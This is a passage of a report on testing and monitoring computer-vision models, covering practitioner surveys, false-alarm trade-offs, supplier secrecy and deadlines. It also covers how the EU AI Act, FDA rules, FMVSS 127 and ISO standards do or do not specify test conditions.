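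The usual advice is to name one person who owns the test and can hold up a release. Shankar and colleagues found dedicated testing teams at companies with higher-stakes products, but those companies also had more money and more reason to be careful, so their example doesn't show what a named owner would achieve elsewhere. Still, naming an owner takes little effort, and people will at least know whom to ask when the limit changes.

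### Tools that do not fit

Cannavale, Pontillo and colleagues recruited 100 practitioners through Prolific in August 2025 for *Understanding Machine Learning Testing in Practice* and asked them why they rarely or never used specialised testing tools. Respondents could choose several reasons.

| Reason | Number choosing it |
|---|---|
| They prefer custom checks with tools they already use | 40 |
| The tools fit poorly with their software or workflow | 36 |
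| Their organisation does not support it | 34 |
| Integration takes too much effort or money | 30 |
| They do not know of suitable tools | 18 |

These are reasons to avoid a kind of product rather than to avoid testing. The most common one may not prevent testing, because if the factory records the lighting for each photograph, an engineer can calculate a score for each condition with a few lines of code. One participant preferred in-house tools to avoid dependencies outside the team's control. Lack of awareness was a major factor in the room-classifier interviews but came last here, although the researchers had screened out people who knew little about testing.

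What the custom checks examine matters more. The same researchers used a language model to classify 2,018 test files from public machine-learning projects. It classified 46% of the files as mainly smoke tests, which check that the program runs without crashing. The winter detector would pass a smoke test on pictures taken at midnight even if its answers were wrong. Only 3.3% of the files mainly used metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a known way, such as by darkening a picture, and checks that the answer changes or stays the same as it should. Yet in the survey, 75 of the 100 practitioners said they used metamorphic testing at least about once a month.

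Several things could explain the gap. Companies may test their private code differently, and each file received only one label. The language model's label matched the researchers' own in only 17 of the 35 files they checked, although they considered most of its other labels defensible. Only about 14% of the projects were identifiably about computer vision. Even so, the gap is a reason to treat people's accounts of their own testing with caution.

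People have similar complaints about monitoring tools. Naveed and colleagues report that 31% of the difficulties people described involved setting up monitors, and another 21% involved connecting them to existing systems. Only about 31 of the 91 participants (34%) answered that question. In cars, a monitor must also run on a small computer with little power to spare, according to one of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees.

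Automatic set-up was the most popular improvement in Naveed and colleagues' survey of practitioners, with 19% of the choices. Abdelkader and colleagues propose ML-On-Rails, a package of checks that tests each input and returns an error code when something looks wrong. After seeing a worked example, 24 of their 30 participants agreed that its check for out-of-distribution data was effective. But this measures how convincing the example was. Showing that the package works would require running it on a deployed system and counting the failures it catches and misses. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their own evidence whether the difficulties persist because of cost, immature tools or lack of awareness.

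### False alarms and extra work

The work and expense of running monitors, including time lost to false alarms, made up the largest group of difficulties in Naveed and colleagues' survey, at 40%. About 31 people answered, so if each named one difficulty, that is about 12 people. This is evidence that some practitioners find monitoring a burden, but not that most do.

Suppose the factory has ten cameras, runs three drift checks on each every day, and raises an alarm whenever a result would have less than a 5% probability if nothing had changed. Even when nothing is wrong, it should expect an average of 1.5 false alarms a day. Investigating them for half an hour each would take more than five hours a week, and after a month somebody will probably mute the alarms.

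A threshold of 0.1% reduces the false alarms to about 11 a year, but it slows detection. If the check's results follow a bell curve, a drift that the 5% threshold catches on 91% of days will trigger the stricter one on only 46%. Grease stays on a lens, though, so the check can still catch it on a later day. If the days are independent, the chance of missing it five days in a row is about 5%, so in nearly every case the factory loses at most a few days' warning. A car entering a fog bank has only seconds to respond, so the same trade-off wouldn't work there.

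In a car, a false alarm from a second check can also hide a correct detection. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees said that adding such a check lowers the share of real objects that the system reports. If a detector finds 95% of pedestrians and the check wrongly rejects 3% of those detections, the system reports about 92% of pedestrians. The interviewee accepted the check for safety but considered the loss a real drawback.

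Better thresholds reduce false alarms as a matter of arithmetic, but these surveys did not test whether engineers then pay more attention to the alarms that remain. The factory could find out by recording, for three months, what each alarm turned out to mean and how long someone took to open it.

### Privacy, contracts and suppliers

Privacy can keep a team from collecting the pictures it needs, as Balayn and colleagues noted for homes. For street scenes, Saeeda and colleagues report that vague requirements under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, add to uncertainty about how to label. An interviewee said that labelling instructions wouldn't have to change later if legal expectations were clear earlier. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, by contrast, privacy was only part of the smallest group of monitoring difficulties, which made up 8% of the total. This may be because many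 of those practitioners work with data that show nobody's face or home.

Blurring faces can protect privacy, but it changes the picture, so a pedestrian detector tested on blurred faces may behave differently in the street. Photographing volunteers who consent avoids this problem but gives a less varied sample. Teams can also run the test where the pictures are already stored and send back only counts, such as 47 misses out of 300 at night. A hospital could do this without releasing any scans, though counts for very small groups might still identify patients.

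Suppliers can also make testing harder by withholding details about their models. A test engineer told Heyn and colleagues that his team's model was a black box because the supplier didn't want to reveal the details. In a study by Abdelkader and colleagues, 14 of the 30 participants complained of poor documentation on how models were trained and on which data. Without that information, a buyer can't check whether its test pictures were in the training set, or use monitors that need the model's internal features.

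Even when the supplier keeps the model's workings secret, a buyer can still do the most important test, which is to run the model on the buyer's own photographs and score its answers in each condition. The contract has to allow this, and it should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. Otherwise, the scores may apply to a version that no longer exists. Heyn and colleagues recommend less restrictive secrecy, but they knew of no study of how secrecy affects a buyer's ability to monitor a model or argue that it is safe.

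### Deadlines

One person interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said of time pressure that anyone who wants to go fast "will not be really accurate". Another said, "Saved annotation days cost us months in model debugging." Both were recalling particular projects, and people remember shortcuts that went wrong better than those that did no harm. The interviews therefore show that deadlines lead teams to cut corners on labelling, but not that the average shortcut loses more time than it saves.

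Pressure can also come from people who want a simple answer. One participant in Cannavale and colleagues' survey mentioned stakeholders who expect a clear pass or fail. A table of 25 test scores doesn't give them that, and an engineer with a day left may find it easier to report one average. Writing pass marks in advance helps, because the team can then summarize the 25 scores as "fails in low sun", which a manager can act on.

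If a company releases a new version every week and a full test takes two weeks, after ten weeks it has released ten versions and tested five. Saeeda and Abraham describe such a backlog as a consequence of fast software updates, though again they infer it rather than measure it. When photography is the slow part, a team can avoid much of the delay by reusing pictures. The factory needs about 25 hours to photograph its plates, but a computer can run the next version on the stored pictures in minutes. The team needs new photographs only when the camera, the products or the operating conditions change.

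When even the stored test takes too long, a team can begin with the cells where earlier models failed. In Wan and Wang's tests of vision-language models, this shortcut missed about a fifth of the affected questions. That risk may be acceptable for a weekly update, provided the team runs the full test before any change that could endanger people.

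## What laws and standards require

Most laws and standards for vision models require good performance in general terms and leave the maker to decide which conditions the model must handle and how to test it. The clearest exception is a US standard for emergency braking in cars, which gives the light levels for its tests in lux.

| Rule | Does it name test conditions? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
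| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US guidance on AI medical devices | Only in broad terms, such as patient groups | Not binding, and partly still a draft in October |
| US rule on medical image analysers | Kinds of variation, but not exact levels | Binding |
| US braking standard FMVSS 127 | Yes | Law, with compliance due in September 2029 and a proposed delay to 2031 |
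| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | No, they describe how to look for them | Voluntary |

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its main technical requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Some have uses that the Act lists, such as recognising people's faces at a distance or evaluating workers. Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

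Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system's training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for its purpose, and to reflect the geographical and practical setting in which people will use it. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must also examine the data for biases. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors and inconsistencies in its surroundings. Under Article 72, the provider must keep collecting and analysing evidence of how the system performs after sale.

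None of these articles specifies a light level, a type of weather or a pass mark. If the winter detector were a high-risk system, an inspector who thought its accuracy at night too low would have to argue that it was not "appropriate", and the provider could reply that the overall accuracy was 95%. Article 10 would help the inspector a little, because long winter nights are part of the setting in northern Europe. Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, but it lets them choose the thresholds.

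The EU intends technical standards to supply the detail missing from the AI Act. A system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The rest were still in development, so providers had no harmonised standard for measuring robustness.

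These delays helped postpone the duties themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

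The amendment also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the European Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template, but it must issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. Providers of the listed uses could therefore have only three months to apply the guidance before they must start monitoring.

A system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. This rule is awkward for drift, because a camera's images can change a great deal while the model's design stays the same.

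### Factory and retail cameras

The AI Act imposes no specific duties for the factory's scratch detector. The 2026 amendment limits "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Its introductory text excludes systems intended solely for automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. Whether a system qualifies depends on the provider's stated purpose, so a similar camera could count as a safety component if it were intended to stop a press when a hand enters the picture.

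Even then, the AI Act's full high-risk rules would not apply directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary, explains that the amendment removed machinery from their direct scope. The Commission must instead write the same requirements into the EU's machinery rules. Cars were already outside that scope, so the Act's Articles 10, 15 and 72 do not directly cover their pedestrian detectors.

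No specific duty applies to a shop camera that counts customers or looks for empty shelves. A camera that searches the crowd for known shoplifters by face is high-risk, and so is one that rates the cashiers. A passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches a passport generally isn't high-risk, even though bad lighting can make it reject the right person.

The United States has no general federal law that requires shops or factories to test such systems, but consumer law can still apply after something goes wrong. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged, among other things, that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had not kept out low-quality images. Other companies can learn from the case, but it does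 not include a list of tests for them to run.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI medical devices before sale, so its staff can ask for particular tests even when no rule lists them. Its broadest advice is a draft from January 2025, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes as covering design, development, deployment and maintenance. The FDA asks makers to describe where their data came from, including the clinical sites, and to report results for different groups of patients. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that developers should validate performance across representative populations and monitor it after release for problems such as drift.

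The draft has waited a long time to be finalized. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its B-list of second-tier priorities. In October 2026, the FDA made it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version will still be a set of recommendations.

An existing FDA regulation is stricter for medical image analysers, programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan for a doctor to check. The maker's test set must include enough cases from each important subgroup to estimate performance there with a confidence interval, so an overall average alone is not enough. Those subgroups include patients with other diseases and images taken in different ways. The regulation doesn't specify which scanners and patients to include, so the maker and the FDA's reviewers decide.

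The FDA also lets a device maker submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, how the maker will make and test each one, and their risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that the maker can then make the covered changes without a new application for each. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the device must remain safe and effective, and that the FDA's August 2025 guidance on what to put in these plans is final but not binding.

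Suppose a company expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan could specify how many scans it will collect from the new machine and what sensitivity the retrained model must reach. If the model falls short, the company can't release the update under the plan. This is a sound way to commit to a pass mark early. But the plan covers only changes the company chooses to make. If a hospital's patients change and the company does nothing, the plan doesn't require a test. Only monitoring could catch that change, and the FDA's general advice on monitoring is in the unfinished draft.

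### Emergency braking in daylight and darkness

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. It requires new cars to warn the driver and brake automatically before they hit a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* specifies conditions that most other rules do not.

| Factor | Inside the test conditions | Outside them |
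|---|---|---|
| Light | At least 2,000 lux, or at most 0.2 lux | Dusk and most lamp-lit streets |
| Low sun | Well to the side of the car | Below 15° and within 25° of the line of travel, ahead or behind |
| Weather | Dry, 0 to 40 °C | Rain, snow, fog, smoke and frost |
| Sensors | Clean | Dirty or covered |
| Road | Dry and even, with nothing overhead | Wet or broken surfaces, bridges and overhead signs |

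The car passes a braking test if it avoids contact. Pedestrian tests take place in daylight and in the dark, and testers run the dark tests with the headlamps on low beam and again on high beam. Tests with a vehicle ahead or with the child mannequin take place only in daylight, although the detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed 63% of children at night.

No test covers light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a ten-thousandfold range that includes a lamp-lit street at about 10 lux. The tests also exclude low sun. In New York on the shortest day of the year, the sun is below 15° for about three and a half of the nine hours of daylight. A carmaker may test in these conditions, but the standard requires the system to work only "under the conditions specified" for the tests.

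FMVSS 127 partly accounts for dirt. Testers use clean sensors, but the car must continuously check for faults, including poor performance caused solely by an obstructed sensor, and warn the driver. The standard does not define an obstruction, so it's unclear whether glare or fog would count. NHTSA's Tesla investigation centres on glare and fog, but the system under investigation also steers, and FMVSS 127 was not written to assess it.

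The compliance date is 1 September 2029 for most carmakers, but it may move. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the rule's warning signals, corrected an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian, and refused the industry's other requests (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024). Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the carmakers' trade association then went to court, and that the case was still on hold in April 2026. The association's president had called the November decision "disastrous" and predicted that the rule would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive. NHTSA had estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

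On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years, to September 2031. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule, and the public can still comment, although its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reads as if the delay were settled. NHTSA says that 2025 car models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It also wants to add a procedure for checking that cars detect and report their own faults. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a campaign group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

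The EU postponed its requirements partly because the standards explaining how to meet them were late. NHTSA wants to postpone its rule because cars struggle in conditions the agency has already defined. Neither delay helps pedestrians, but NHTSA's came with public information about where the technology falls short.

### Standards for the development process

Carmakers also use standards that describe how to find dangerous conditions instead of listing them. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that can arise when nothing is broken, such as a working camera that misses a pedestrian in glare. Engineers look for "triggering conditions" that could lead to harm, estimate the risk, and change the design or restrict where the system can operate. They then test whether the remaining risk meets a criterion they set themselves. They also search for hazardous situations nobody has thought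 of yet.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this kind of work to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the AI, the datasets, testing, and monitoring in use. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

A team that followed ISO 21448 properly would have to consider fog and low sun, which FMVSS 127 leaves out. But two carmakers could both follow the ISO standard, test in fog of different densities and set different pass marks. A buyer could not compare their results, and would probably never see them.

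### The argument over named test conditions

The advantage of naming specific test conditions is that everyone can tell what a pass means. The factory and its supplier could disagree about what counts as "normal factory lighting", but not about a limit of 0.2 lux. Named conditions also let a regulator or a rival repeat the test, and they set a minimum for companies that would otherwise choose only easy conditions.

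A clear pass can still be weak evidence, because a car that hits the mannequin in one run out of ten has a 90% chance of passing any single run.

Critics worry more that companies will tune their products to the test, as has happened with crash tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, began crashing the driver's-side front corner of cars into a barrier. Carmakers strengthened that side. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side, and only one did well enough for the same rating. Similarly, a detector trained for two light levels could improve more at those levels than at others.

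NHTSA lets testers choose some conditions from a range, so carmakers have to prepare for the whole range. This partly guards against them tuning their systems to fixed test conditions. In the test with a stopped vehicle, testers can choose any speed from 10 to 80 km/h when the driver does not brake. When the vehicle ahead is braking, they can also choose any gap from 12 to 40 metres. The agency could also let testers choose any light level between darkness and full daylight, but this would mean more testing for carmakers that are already struggling.

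The other objection is that conditions differ by use. The factory's belt gets 300 to 600 lux, a range that FMVSS 127 doesn't test, and lux is irrelevant to a chest X-ray. A common list suits cars unusually well because they all do much the same job on similar roads. A single list for every high-risk system under the AI Act would be either very long or useless, so the EU has good reason to leave the details to standards, provided that those standards are published.

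A fixed list of required tests gives companies no legal reason to test anything else. Some omissions are hard to avoid, because US law requires vehicle standards to be practicable and objective, and fog is difficult to produce on demand. The FDA's regulation on image analysers suggests that a regulator could instead name the kinds of variation a maker must report on and leave the exact levels open. Under a similar rule for braking, a carmaker would have to publish how its system performs in fog and state the visibility in metres. It could still choose to test in thin fog, but buyers and rivals would be able to see that it had.
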